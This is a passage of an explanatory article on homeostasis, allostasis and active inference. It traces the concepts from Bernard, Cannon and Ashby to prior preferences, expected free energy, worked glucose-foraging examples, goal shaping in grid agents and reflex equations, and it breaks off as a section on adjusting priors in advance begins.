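# Allostasis and prior preferences in embodied agents: how regulating a body shapes what an agent acts for

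## What are homeostasis and allostasis, and what counts as a body in a model?

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar, water content and similar quantities near the values its tissues need. Allostasis is a newer and more contested term for anticipatory regulation, in which the body acts before a quantity moves too far from the value it needs, or changes the value it defends. Both terms come from physiology and have since spread to active inference, a theory in which a brain or an artificial agent has a probabilistic model of its own sensations and acts to bring about the sensations it expects. In active inference, a probability distribution called the agent's prior preferences represents the values a body needs.

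Physiologists disagree about what the two words mean, and modellers inherited the disagreement along with the words.

### From a constant interior to essential variables

The starting idea came from the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who argued that tissues live in the fluids that bathe them rather than in the outside world. He called these fluids the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. In his most famous sentence, from 1878, he described the fixity of this environment as the condition of a free and independent life. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, compare that sentence with the rest of his lectures and find that he meant fixity less strictly than the sentence's reputation suggests. He wrote that water has a "relative constancy" and that oxygen stays "more or less constant". He cared about constancy because it lets a bird or a mammal carry on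 with its activities whatever the weather, while a cold-blooded animal speeds up and slows down with its surroundings.

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined "homeostasis" in 1926 and treated it fully in 1929. He chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because the states he was describing vary. In his examples, human temperature moves between 36.3°C and 37.3°C on a normal day, and certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate at 42–43°C. Blood glucose ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms don't appear until it falls to about 45, and Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 a margin of safety. Surplus glucose seeps into connective tissue and later returns to the blood, or the liver stores it as glycogen. As Cannon described them, none of these processes requires a part that compares a measurement with a target.

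That part came from engineering. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and the other founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, built their theory around negative feedback: measure a quantity, compare it with a set point, act to shrink the difference. Physiologists took the scheme over. Harold Hammel's 1965 law for body temperature is a clean example:

R − R₀ = α (T − T*)

Here R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ its resting rate, T the measured temperature and T* the set point. The constant α sets the strength and direction of the response. For heat production it is negative, so a body colder than its set point burns more fuel. Textbooks later presented this kind of loop as homeostasis itself. Bechtel and Bich argue that later critics of homeostasis were attacking the cyberneticists' version of it, and the textbook definitions they quote support their argument.

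W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, gave the idea the form that modellers still use. In *Design for a Brain* he called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the organism's essential variables, the internal quantities on which its survival depends, within physiological limits. His definition leaves the mechanism open and covers actions in the world as well as processes inside the body. An experienced cat regulates its skin temperature by moving nearer as a fire burns low and backing away when it flares, which a kitten that walks into the fire has not yet learned to do. An antelope walking to a river is likewise regulating its body's water, as a kidney does when it retains water.

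Ashby also put a limit on what any regulator can do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* a disturbance threatens the essential variables, a regulator picks a response, and the world determines the outcome from the two together. Suppose that any single fixed response would let every different disturbance through as a different outcome. Then, with the variety (the number of distinct possibilities) measured in logarithms,

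V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Under the law of requisite variety, an animal with three responses can cut the spread of outcomes to a third at best. In Ashby's diagram, the regulator receives its information from the disturbance, so it can act before the essential variable changes. The cybernetic tradition therefore already allowed for early action, even if the thermostat became its best-known example.

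### Blood pressure before a sprint

When a person stands up quickly, the pressure in the large arteries drops. Sensors in the vessel walls register the drop, centres in the brain make the heart beat faster and the small arteries contract, and the pressure recovers. This is feedback control, in which the controller receives information about the quantity it regulates and acts only after an error occurs.

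Skeletal muscle uses about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort, according to the neuroscientist Peter Sterling, writing in Schulkin's collection *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004). A controller that waited for a shortfall would respond too late. A runner's blood pressure rises on the starting line, before the exertion begins. *Stratodynamics*, a theoretical paper on layered biological responses, groups this rise with the cortisol that climbs before waking and the insulin that the pancreas can release at the sight of food. Engineers call this feedforward control, in which the controller receives information that predicts a disturbance and responds while the error is still zero.

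Bodies use both feedforward and feedback control. Feedforward control needs a model, learned or inherited, of what follows what, and its predictions can be wrong. If the starting gun never fires, the runner's blood pressure has risen unnecessarily. Feedback control needs no forecast and also corrects for disturbances that nobody foresaw.

The reflex that restores blood pressure when a person stands up too fast also resists a rise in pressure, so the brain has to override it for the runner's pressure to climb. If the demand persists, Sterling writes, all the mechanisms reset to work around the new level. The runner's body has then both prepared for a need and changed the value it defends. Much of the confusion about allostasis starts with these two processes, which often occur together but don't have to. An animal that moves into the shade before it overheats anticipates a need without changing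 its set point. A fever changes the set point, but in response to an infection that has already arrived.

*Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) describes a test, credited to the physiologist Christopher Gordon, for telling whether a change reflects a moved set point or a regulator failing to hold the old one. The test is whether the body opposes the change or promotes it. Gordon calls a change "forced" if the body opposes it, as when a person in a hot room sweats, and "regulated" if the body promotes it, as when a person with a rising fever shivers and pulls up the blankets.

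### Sterling and Eyer's proposal

Sterling and Eyer introduced the word "allostasis", meaning stability through change, in *Allostasis* (1988). Sterling recalls canvassing door to door in poor Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s and meeting many residents half-paralysed by stroke, which he rarely saw at home. His colleague Joseph Eyer had gathered figures linking stroke, heart disease and hypertension with migration, unemployment, segregation and divorce. They reasoned that if social disruption raises blood pressure through the brain, a drug that forces the pressure down treats the effect rather than the cause. They wanted a name for two claims, that bodily parameters vary and that the variation anticipates demand.

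Sterling's main example is a recording of one healthy adult's arterial pressure, taken every five minutes for 24 hours. The pressure stays around 110/70 for two hours, falls to 80/50 as the subject dozes in a lecture, and jumps to 150/70 when someone pricks him with a pin. It reaches 170/90 during sex and falls to about 70/40 in sleep, with one hour as low as 55/30. Sterling sees no sign of a defended set point in this recording. He argues that the usual pressure is just the one that suits the most frequent demand.

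The trace rules out a tightly held fixed set point, but not one that moves with circumstances, because a good regulator tracking a moving set point would produce much the same trace. Sterling rejects this alternative, arguing that even in a fever, temperature responds to specific signals. That argument seems more like a preference for one description over the other than an empirical finding.

Sterling's *Allostasis: a model of predictive regulation* (2012) emphasizes efficiency. It treats regulation as serving survival and reproduction, with constancy at most a means to those ends. The body uses feedback everywhere, but feedback is wasteful as a primary method because it corrects errors only after they happen. A brain that forecasts needs can make errors smaller and rarer, and it can move resources between organs so that none has to keep a large reserve. During peak effort, for instance,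 the kidneys and the gut each go from receiving roughly a fifth of the heart's output to about one per cent, which leaves more blood for the muscles. Behaviour is part of the same system, as when an animal saves energy by moving to a warmer place before its body cools. Of these points, the one about behaviour applies most directly to agents that choose actions.

### What people mean by the word

By 2014, researchers had coined about a dozen rival terms for regulation that doesn't work like a thermostat, including rheostasis, heterostasis and predictive homeostasis. Allostasis became the most popular term, but researchers had not agreed on its meaning. Ramsay and Woods report that even the contributors to one edited volume on allostasis differed considerably about what it was.

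Many writers use "allostasis" to mean anticipation. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, define it as the brain anticipating the body's needs and trying to meet them before they arise. Others use it to mean a shift in the set point. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, formally define it as a change in the prior beliefs that fix the set points of bodily reflexes, although elsewhere in the paper they use the word for anticipatory control in general. Both groups think the brain models the body, so readers cannot infer the intended sense from an author's school.

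A third camp sees no need for a separate concept of allostasis. Roger Carpenter, in a 2004 article that Ramsay and Woods discuss, called allostasis a vague cluster of ideas that had always been part of homeostasis, and blamed bad teaching for the belief that homeostasis means direct feedback to a fixed value. Day (2005), in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, attributed the new term largely to misunderstandings of homeostasis. Bettinger and Friston (2023), in *conceptual foundations of physiological regulation incorporating the free energy principle*, also find much of what people credit to allostasis in the original descriptions of homeostasis. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who founded active inference, therefore does not treat the two concepts as opposites.

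This camp has the stronger argument about set points. Cannon described ranges, and Hammel and his colleagues were publishing models with adjustable set points in the 1960s, about 25 years before the word allostasis existed. The camp's historical claim about anticipation is weaker. Ramsay and Woods now count anticipatory responses as homeostatic, but they find neither learning nor anticipation in Cannon's descriptions of homeostasis. The strongest evidence for the claim is that Cannon knew of Pavlov's work on digestive secretions that begin before any food arrives. Some researchers still reject the broader definition, including the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who argues that a response is homeostatic only if a deviation has triggered it.

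Data cannot always distinguish homeostasis from allostasis, because the same measurement can fit both. For example, blood glucose dips shortly before a meal. The dip could be an error that makes the animal eat, but it could equally be preparation for the meal, since animals that expect food release insulin early, which limits the rise in glucose after they eat.

In physiology, "set point" means only that a body behaves as if it held a reference value. An international commission of thermal physiologists remarked in 2001 that the thermoregulatory system has no explicit central reference signal. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky prefers the term "balance point" for the level at which many semi-independent loops happen to settle. In a simulated agent, by contrast, the programmer has usually set an explicit reference value.

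From here on, homeostasis means only correcting a deviation after it occurs. Allostasis means either acting before a deviation occurs or moving the set point, with the sense specified where the difference matters.

Sterling and Eyer thought of allostasis as efficient, but Bruce McEwen, who studied stress hormones, was more interested in how it wears the body down. In 1993 he and Eliot Stellar proposed the term "allostatic load" for the wear on a body from the prolonged effort of holding a variable away from its former level. McEwen (1998) gives an example: in some people blood pressure stays up for several hours after a stressful arithmetic test, and many of them have a parent with hypertension. Day reasonably asked why this should not be called homeostatic load, since corrective responses cause wear too. This wear occurs in real animals under either name, but designers seldom include it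 in simulated agents.

### What a modeller calls a body

In this literature "embodied" rarely implies a physical body. It means that the agent has internal quantities it must look after. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on adaptive behaviour, states the condition in Ashby's terms: an organism keeps its essential variables within viable limits, or it faces disintegration and death. To turn that into a program, a modeller typically needs a variable that runs down by itself, a limit at which the agent dies, an internal signal that reports the variable with some noise, and at least one action that replenishes it. For energy this comes to two lines:

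Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ − d + g(aₜ)

oₜ = Eₜ + noise

The energy E falls by d at every step and rises by g when the action a is eating. The agent doesn't observe E directly. It receives only a noisy signal o, which is the model's version of interoception, the sensing and inferring of one's own bodily state. The run ends if E reaches zero, so an agent that starts with ten units and loses one per step dies after ten steps if it never eats.

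Most such agents exist only in simulation. Some have no spatial world, so instead of walking to food they choose from a set of actions, one of which increases a number. Others move around a small grid with food in one corner.

Ashby's examples show some of what this leaves out. Sweating cools an animal only if the surrounding air is not already saturated, and deeper breathing clears carbon dioxide only if the air contains less than about five per cent of it. Real regulation depends on the physics of the surroundings, which the modeller has settled in the two lines above by choosing g. The physiologist F. Eugene Yates once complained that engineered models teach nothing about biology, because the programmers are "ghosts in those machines" and the purposes the models display are the programmers' own. Ramsay and Woods rightly find this a little extreme, but they keep its main point, which applies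 to nearly every simulation in this field. Building a plausible system that regulates well shows that a mechanism could work, but leaves open whether any animal works that way.

### Inference from a thermometer reading

The agent with the noisy signal has to estimate its own state, and active inference treats this as a probability problem. For example, when a thermometer measures a person's temperature, x is the true core temperature, which is hidden, and y is the number on the display.

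A *generative model* is a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations. It multiplies the probability of each temperature by the probability of a reading given that temperature:

p(y, x) = p(y | x) p(x)

The second factor is the *prior*, what the agent believes before looking. Say it is a bell curve centred on 37.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.5:

p(x) = N(37.0, 0.5²)

The thermometer errs too, with a standard deviation of 0.25. *Precision* is the sharpness of such a curve, the inverse of its variance:

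π = 1/σ²

The prior therefore has a precision of 4 and the thermometer a precision of 16. Now the display shows 38.0. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the belief after looking:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

For bell curves, the result is an average weighted by precision: (4 × 37.0 + 16 × 38.0) / 20 = 37.8°C. A less precise thermometer, with a precision of 1, would have moved the estimate only to 37.2°C. Stephan and colleagues describe the same weighting in a layered model of the brain, where a prediction error changes a belief more if the incoming signal is precise and less if the belief is already precise.

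*Surprise* measures how improbable the reading was under the model as a whole:

S(y) = −ln p(y)

It is a technical quantity and need not feel like anything. In this example a reading of 37.0 carries a surprise of 0.34 and a reading of 38.0 carries 1.94. (With continuous quantities the absolute numbers depend on the units, so only the difference means much.)

Computing p(y) requires a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the reading. That is easy for one thermometer and hopeless for a realistic model of a body. *Variational free energy* gets round the sum. The agent adopts a trial belief q(x) and adjusts it to make F as small as possible:

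F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(y, x)] ≥ −ln p(y)

Here E_q is the average under the trial belief q. F is never less than the surprise, and equals it exactly when q is the true posterior. An agent that ignores the display and keeps its prior has a free energy of about 9.5, and moving to the posterior lowers this to 1.94. The name comes from thermodynamics, but Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, stress that this quantity is different from the Helmholtz free energy of physics, though the two can be formally related. F was originally a tool for approximate inference.

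No change of belief can push the free energy below 1.94 while the thermometer shows 38.0. The agent has to change the reading, which it can do by cooling the body. When the thermometer shows 37.0, the surprise drops to 0.34. This is the step from perception to active inference, and it turns the prior into something like Hammel's set point. The same distribution now both predicts observations and sets the target for action, and these two uses can conflict. If a patient's prior were updated on a week of fever, the patient would come to expect 39°C and would then have no reason to cool down. Models that plan ahead therefore commonly keep a separate distribution, the prior preference, for the observations the agent is to bring about, and use it to score possible courses of action by their expected free energy.

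## How does a set point become a preference over observations?

A modeller turns a set point into a prior preference by choosing a probability distribution over observations that peaks at the set point and falls off on either side. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024), which simulates an agent with an artificial physiology, treats homeostatic set points this way, as preferences for certain sensory data. The shape of the distribution matters as much as the position of its peak, because the shape determines how undesirable each deviation is.

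### A bell curve around 37 degrees

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the simplest choice is a Gaussian. Its mean μ is the set point and its variance σ² expresses how much deviation the agent tolerates. The cost of a reading y is its surprise under this curve:

−ln p(y) = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The second term is the same for every reading, so it cancels when an agent compares two readings, leaving only the first. With a set point of 37°C, the first term for a reading of 38°C is 2 nats if the standard deviation is 0.5°C and 0.5 nats if it is 1°C. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A value of 2 nats means that the reading is about 7.4 times less probable than one at the set point.) The first term grows with the square of the deviation, so for a reading of 39°C it is 8 nats with the smaller standard deviation and 2 nats with the larger.

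The penalty of 2 nats is higher than the 1.6 in the earlier thermometer example because this curve applies directly to the readings, whereas the thermometer's errors widened the earlier curve.

Stephan and colleagues use this construction for bodily reflexes. The mean of the distribution is the set point, and its variance reflects the range of values compatible with life. Blood oxygen therefore gets a very tight distribution and blood pressure a wider one. Their simulated body then moves in whichever direction lowers the surprise. If the sensor reports the variable x without distortion, the rule is

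dx/dt ∝ −(y − μ) / σ²

This has the same form as Hammel's law for body temperature, with the precision 1/σ² setting the strength of the response. One degree of overheating produces a response four times as strong when the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees as when it is 1 degree. Precision therefore determines both how bad a deviation is and how strongly the agent responds to it.

The curve must also stay fixed, or the feverish patient will come to expect 39°C. Stephan and colleagues clamp its mean and variance so that incoming signals cannot revise them. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), Da Costa, Parr and colleagues propose the same for preferences they consider innate, such as a body temperature of around 37°C and certain concentrations of oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose. They make the agent infinitely certain of these values so that experience cannot change them,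 whereas other models let preferences adapt.

A Gaussian is a crude description of what a body needs. If it is centred on 37°C, it makes 32°C exactly as bad as 42°C. The penalty keeps rising as the temperature moves further from the set point, but nothing marks the temperature at which the animal dies.

The preference also needs a value for σ, and the theory gives limited help in finding one. Da Costa and colleagues identify an agent's preferences with the distribution of states to which a living system keeps returning, which suggests estimating σ from measurements of healthy animals. Suppose that Cannon's normal daily range for human temperature, 36.3°C to 37.3°C, covers two standard deviations on each side of the mean. The mean is then 36.8°C, the standard deviation is 0.25°C, and a reading of 38°C carries a penalty of about 11.5 nats instead of 2. The penalty therefore depends heavily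 on a modelling choice. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) remark in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences or to what follows from the specification.

### Four arrays and a hungry agent

Following the slope of the surprise works when the agent can change the variable directly, but hunger is harder to regulate this way. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) point out in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* that a meal changes blood glucose minutes or even hours after the animal eats it, so the animal can't tell from the present error which action will remove it. The agent has to predict what each policy, or sequence of actions, would do to its body and compare the predictions with its preferences.

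Models that plan in this way usually divide the bodily variable into a few levels and time into steps. The agent's knowledge then fits into four arrays of numbers:

- A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. For glucose, it describes how reliable the internal signal is.
- B holds the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- C holds the preferences.
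- D holds the agent's belief about the state in which it starts.

Take an agent whose glucose can be low, normal or high, and whose internal signal is always right. It is a little hungry, and D gives a probability of 0.3 to low glucose, 0.6 to normal and 0.1 to high. If it rests for one step, low glucose stays low, normal glucose drops to low half the time, and high glucose drops to normal half the time. If it forages, low glucose rises to normal a third of the time, and otherwise the level stays as it was. Applying B to D gives the agent's two predictions:

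| Glucose | Believed now (D) | Preferred (C) | Predicted after resting | Predicted after foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The *risk* of a policy π measures how far its predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

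risk(π) = Σₒ Q(o | π) ln [Q(o | π) / C(o)]

Q is the agent's prediction and C(o) is the preferred probability of observation o. For resting, the three terms are 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.08, 0.35 ln(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.29 and 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ −0.03, which add up to about 0.75 nats. For foraging, they are 0.14, −0.09 and 0, which add up to about 0.05 nats. Nearly all the risk of resting comes from the high probability of low glucose.

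Expected free energy adds a second term, *ambiguity*, which is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe if it knew the true state:

G(π) = risk(π) + E_Q(s | π)[H[P(o | s)]]

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. This agent's signal is always right, so both policies have an ambiguity of zero. When a policy runs over several steps, the agent sums G over them.

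A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, giving more to policies with a lower G:

P(π) = e^(−γG(π)) / Σ e^(−γG(π′))

The sum runs over all policies π′ the agent considers. The *policy precision* γ sets how sharply the agent discriminates between good and bad scores. The probability of foraging is about 67% when γ = 1 and about 94% when γ = 4.

Whether the agent forages 67% of the time depends on how it chooses. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024), the agent draws a policy at random from these probabilities, so it would rest one time in three. Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action and take the action with the highest total, so the same agent would forage every time.

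Papers also differ in what they store in C. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) stores raw scores on a logarithmic scale and applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. The preferences in the table would then be scores of 0, 2.08 and 0, because normal glucose is eight times as probable as either alternative and the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Entering 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 as scores would give preferences of about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the agent would forage 56% of the time instead of 67%. Anyone comparing published values of C has to check which convention each paper uses.

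### Ambiguity, and an objection to matching

Suppose moving makes the agent's glucose signal less reliable. Foraging then has higher ambiguity than resting. If the gap reaches 0.7 nats, it cancels foraging's advantage in risk, and the agent becomes indifferent between foraging and resting.

The reason for including such a term is easier to see in another form of the same equation. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that

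G(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

so an agent that minimises G looks for policies that both teach it something about hidden states and lead to preferred observations. They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, the agent doesn't know which is which, and it cannot leave an arm once it has entered. A cue in a separate place reveals the side of the reward. In their example, the preferences give a weight of 3 to observing the reward, 2 to observing neither and 1 to observing the loss.

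Entering an arm blindly has an average log weight of 0.55, which is worse than the 0.69 for staying out. Visiting the cue yields ln 2 (0.69) nats of information. The agent can then enter the correct arm, where it expects the reward with probability 0.98, and the average log weight rises to 1.08. The information gain gives the agent a reason to visit the cue before it knows what the cue will show.

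Gottwald and Braun question both parts of the score. They doubt that a rational agent should care about anything beyond the probabilities of outcomes, but two policies that predict the same observations can have different scores if one involves more ambiguous hidden states. They also object that the risk term makes an agent match its preferred distribution rather than seek the best outcome it can get.

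The glucose example shows how much this second objection matters. If the agent can also take a measured dose of sugar that is certain to produce normal glucose, the risk of taking the dose is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, while the risk of foraging is only 0.05. With an accurate signal, there is no ambiguity to offset this difference, so the agent prefers foraging, despite its 30% chance of abnormal glucose. An agent that maximised expected log preference would take the dose, which scores −0.22 against −0.85 for foraging. The dose has the higher risk because preferences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, read literally, specify an abnormal level one time in five, and the dose never produces one.

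A modeller can fix this by sharpening the preferences. With values of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the risk of the dose falls to 0.02 and the risk of foraging rises to 0.59. But a distribution this sharp may no longer describe how a healthy body varies, which was the most natural source for the numbers. For an essential variable, it seems better to treat C as specifying what the agent should avoid, and how strongly, than as describing healthy variation.

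### A belief, a wanted state and a wanted signal

Three distributions in such a model can look like "the agent's prior about glucose". D is a belief about the body's present state, and evidence should change it. A preference over states describes the glucose level the agent should bring about. A preference over observations describes the signal the agent should receive.

Confusing the belief with a preference makes the agent wrong about its own body. If a programmer copied C into D, the agent would start every run 80% sure that its glucose was normal, however hungry its simulated body was. Grimbly and colleagues make the distinction in nearly these terms: a state prior is a belief about the body, and a preference specifies the observations the agent wants.

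Accounts differ on whether the preference distribution belongs inside the generative model. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep it outside, while Da Costa and colleagues put it inside, as a kind of optimism that makes preferred sensations more probable under the agent's model. Pezzulo and colleagues likewise describe prior expectations as encoding the value that evolution has given to an animal's states. Gottwald and Braun object that researchers have merged the model with the desired distribution in at least two ways, and that neither follows from first principles.

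An agent calculates the same risk whether C, its preference distribution over observations, is part of its generative model or separate from it. But if C is part of the model, it has to be clamped so that learning doesn't change it. Keeping C separate protects it more simply, though it means no longer treating a preference as just another prediction.

The difference between wanting a state and wanting a signal is easy to miss when signals are accurate. A feverish patient who only wants the thermometer to show 37.0 can either cool down or dip the thermometer in cool water. If he wants his body temperature to be 37.0 and understands how the water changes the reading, he has no reason to dip the thermometer. Simulated agents can seldom tamper with their own sensors, so most published models don't show this difference.

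With ordinary noise, it does matter whether the preferences apply to true glucose levels or to signals. Suppose the glucose signal is right 80% of the time and shows each of the two wrong levels 10% of the time. The ambiguity is then 0.64 nats whatever the agent does, so it cancels out when the agent compares resting with foraging. An agent with preferences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 over true levels still forages 67% of the time. If the same preferences apply to signals, it forages 62% of the time, because noise makes the signals it expects after foraging more like those it expects after resting, which gives it less reason to prefer one action over the other.

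Da Costa and colleagues give the exact relation for the case where the preferred signals follow from the preferred states by way of A:

risk over states = risk over observations + E_Q(o | π) [D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ P(s | o))]

The last term compares what the agent would believe after each observation with what it would believe if its preferences had come true. They suggest assuming that this term is small, which lets a modeller work with observations when the agent doesn't yet know the structure of its world. The assumption fails for the noisy glucose signal. Resting has a risk of 0.75 nats over states but only 0.33 over signals, so the neglected term, at about 0.42 nats, is larger than the one that remains.

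Researchers currently define risk over either states or observations. Da Costa and colleagues use states, as does *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), which connects preferences over states with reward. Van Oostrum and colleagues and Grimbly and colleagues use observations. A body needs to be in the right states, since a reassuring signal doesn't provide food. But an agent that hasn't yet learned what its internal signals mean may only be able to define preferences over observations.

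In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), the agent receives a noisy signal with six levels, from 0 to 5, for each bodily need, and its preferences concentrate softly near the full level. This suits a store such as energy, where the danger is running out. It would not suit temperature or blood glucose, which can also be too high, and it is not really a set point in Hammel's sense. In the later model by Grimbly and colleagues, some preferences are for food and water in the outside world, and the agent strengthens them as it infers that it is hungrier or thirstier. These preferences are for signs of something that will help the body, rather than for values of the bodily variable itself.

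### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues tested how the shape of a preference affects behaviour and learning in agents that have no bodies to regulate. Each agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right. It always knows which tile it is on, but it has to learn what its four moves do.

The agents differed in two ways. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, and a *soft* goal spreads it over several tiles according to how many moves away they are. Some agents had a single preference distribution for the whole episode. Others had a different distribution for each time step, so that their preferences traced out a route of intermediate goals, a technique called goal shaping. (Reinforcement learning has close counterparts in sparse and dense rewards and in reward shaping.)

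Combining these options gave four kinds of agent. Torresan and colleagues trained ten of each kind for 200 episodes. Each episode had five time steps, so an agent made four moves and had 256 possible policies. Only six of these reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right.

Agents with hard intermediate goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents with soft intermediate goals took longer, and a few still failed occasionally after the main learning phase ended around episode 17. Agents without intermediate goals improved at first, did much worse around episode 50, and then recovered, with at least 60% succeeding in most later episodes.

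Without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals spent 15% of all time steps on the goal tile, and agents with hard goals spent 14.2%. The maximum is 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of its five steps. With ten agents of each kind, a gap this small is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

The successful agents, which had intermediate goals, learned less about their surroundings. They settled on one route and had little reason to try anything else. Agents with only a final goal found all six routes and learned more about what each move does from each tile. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might therefore cope better if a route were blocked, but the experiment had no such obstacles.

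### Why an unfamiliar policy can look safe

At some points in training, the agents without intermediate goals gave better risk scores to policies that fail to reach the goal than to policies that succeed. Torresan and colleagues trace this to policies that the agents had rarely tried. An agent that doesn't know where a policy leads predicts a spread of possible tiles. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a sharply peaked preference is smaller for a spread-out prediction than for a confident prediction of the wrong tile.

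The effect can be large. Suppose a hard goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. Confidently predicting a wrong tile then has a risk of 4.6 nats, while considering all nine tiles equally likely has a risk of only 1.9. A successful route that spends its first three moves on wrong tiles and reaches the goal on the fourth has a total risk of 13.9. A policy about which the agent knows nothing has a total risk of 7.6 over the same four moves.

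Intermediate goals remove the problem because each tile along the intended route is the preferred one when the agent reaches it. Softer preferences reduce it. Two other features of the model kept the agents from failing completely. An unfamiliar policy explains past observations badly, which lowers its overall probability. The agents also chose the action with the most support across all policies, so one badly scored policy could not determine the action. Torresan and colleagues also see some benefit in the effect, since it pushes agents to try action sequences whose consequences they don't yet know.

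This kind of exploration could be dangerous for an agent with a body. With the earlier glucose preferences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a familiar food that leaves glucose low for three steps and restores it on the fourth has a total risk of about 7.1 nats. An unknown food, after which the agent considers all three levels equally likely at every step, has a total risk of about 2.0 nats. On risk alone, the hungry agent would choose the unknown food over the one it knows will work. A modeller could prevent this with a bodily version of goal shaping, in which the preferences tolerate low glucose until digestion has had time to act, but somebody would first have to know the normal course of recovery.

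### From a grid to a body

A soft goal on a grid resembles a wide bell curve around a set point, because both make some misses preferable to others. The experiment therefore gives evidence that the sharpness and timing of preferences affect which policies an agent chooses and, through those choices, what it learns.

The grid task differs from regulating a body in several ways. An agent that reaches the goal tile has finished its task, but glucose starts to fall again after reaching its normal level, so an agent with a body has to keep acting for as long as it lives. Nothing on the grid runs down, no mistake is fatal, and every episode starts from the same position. The grid agent also has only one goal, while an animal's needs can conflict, since it may have to get cold in order to drink.

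Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only preferences over states, in a small world that the agents could observe perfectly. A state and an observation are the same thing on their grid, so a modeller cannot use the results to choose between a preference for a healthy body and a preference for healthy signals. The results also cannot show whether a narrow or a wide tolerance keeps an agent alive longer, because that depends on how fast the variable drifts, how noisy the signal is and how close the lethal limit is.

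## How does an agent correct a bodily error, and how does it prevent one?

An agent can correct an error such as overheating with a reflex, because sweating changes its temperature quickly and in a known direction. To prevent an error, it needs some forecast of what its body will go through. It can use the forecast to change the levels its reflexes maintain, or to choose actions that keep the error from arising.

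### A reflex made from a rule for perception

Stephan and colleagues derive their bodily reflex from an equation for perception. Suppose a brain is estimating a constant bodily state x from a series of noisy signals y. Its current belief has mean μ and precision π, and the signal has precision π_data. If the signal reports x without distortion, each new reading changes the belief as follows:

new μ = μ + [π_data / (π + π_data)] (y − μ)

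new π = π + π_data

This applies the weighted average from the thermometer example to each new reading. Each reading makes the belief more precise, so later readings change it less.

To turn this into a reflex, Stephan and colleagues clamp the belief at a mean of μ_prior and a precision of π_prior, and let the prediction error change the body instead:

a = −π_prior (y − μ_prior) ∂g/∂x

dx/dt = a / λ

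Here a is the action, and g maps the bodily state x to the signal, so ∂g/∂x is 1 for an undistorted sensor. The time constant λ is short for the reflex that steadies blood pressure and long for anything that works through hormones.

In their simulation, the set point and the precision both start at 1, and each perturbation has a size of 1.5. If a perturbation is sudden and the signal has no noise, the equations have a simple solution:

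x(t) = μ_prior + (x₀ − μ_prior) e^(−π_prior t/λ)

The deviation therefore shrinks by a constant proportion in each unit of time, and a higher precision makes it shrink faster:

| Time since the perturbation (in units of λ) | Deviation left, precision 1 | Deviation left, precision 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The action starts at a strength of 1.5 with the lower precision and 6 with the higher one, and weakens as x approaches the set point.

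High precision also makes the reflex respond more strongly to sensor noise. In the simulation, the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the agent corrects itself once every tenth of λ, these errors alone make x wander with a standard deviation of about 0.06 at precision 1 and 0.125 at precision 4.

Under a steady load, the error never fully disappears, because the reflex acts only while there is an error. If cold weather keeps pulling x down at a rate of 0.5 per λ, x settles 0.5 below the set point at precision 1 and 0.125 below it at precision 4. Engineers usually correct this by adding a response to the accumulated error. The problem doesn't arise in this simulation because the perturbations are brief.

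### Changing the prior in advance

In allostasis as Stephan and colleagues define it, a higher level of the brain predicts what is coming and adjusts the mean of the reflex's prior, its precision, or both:

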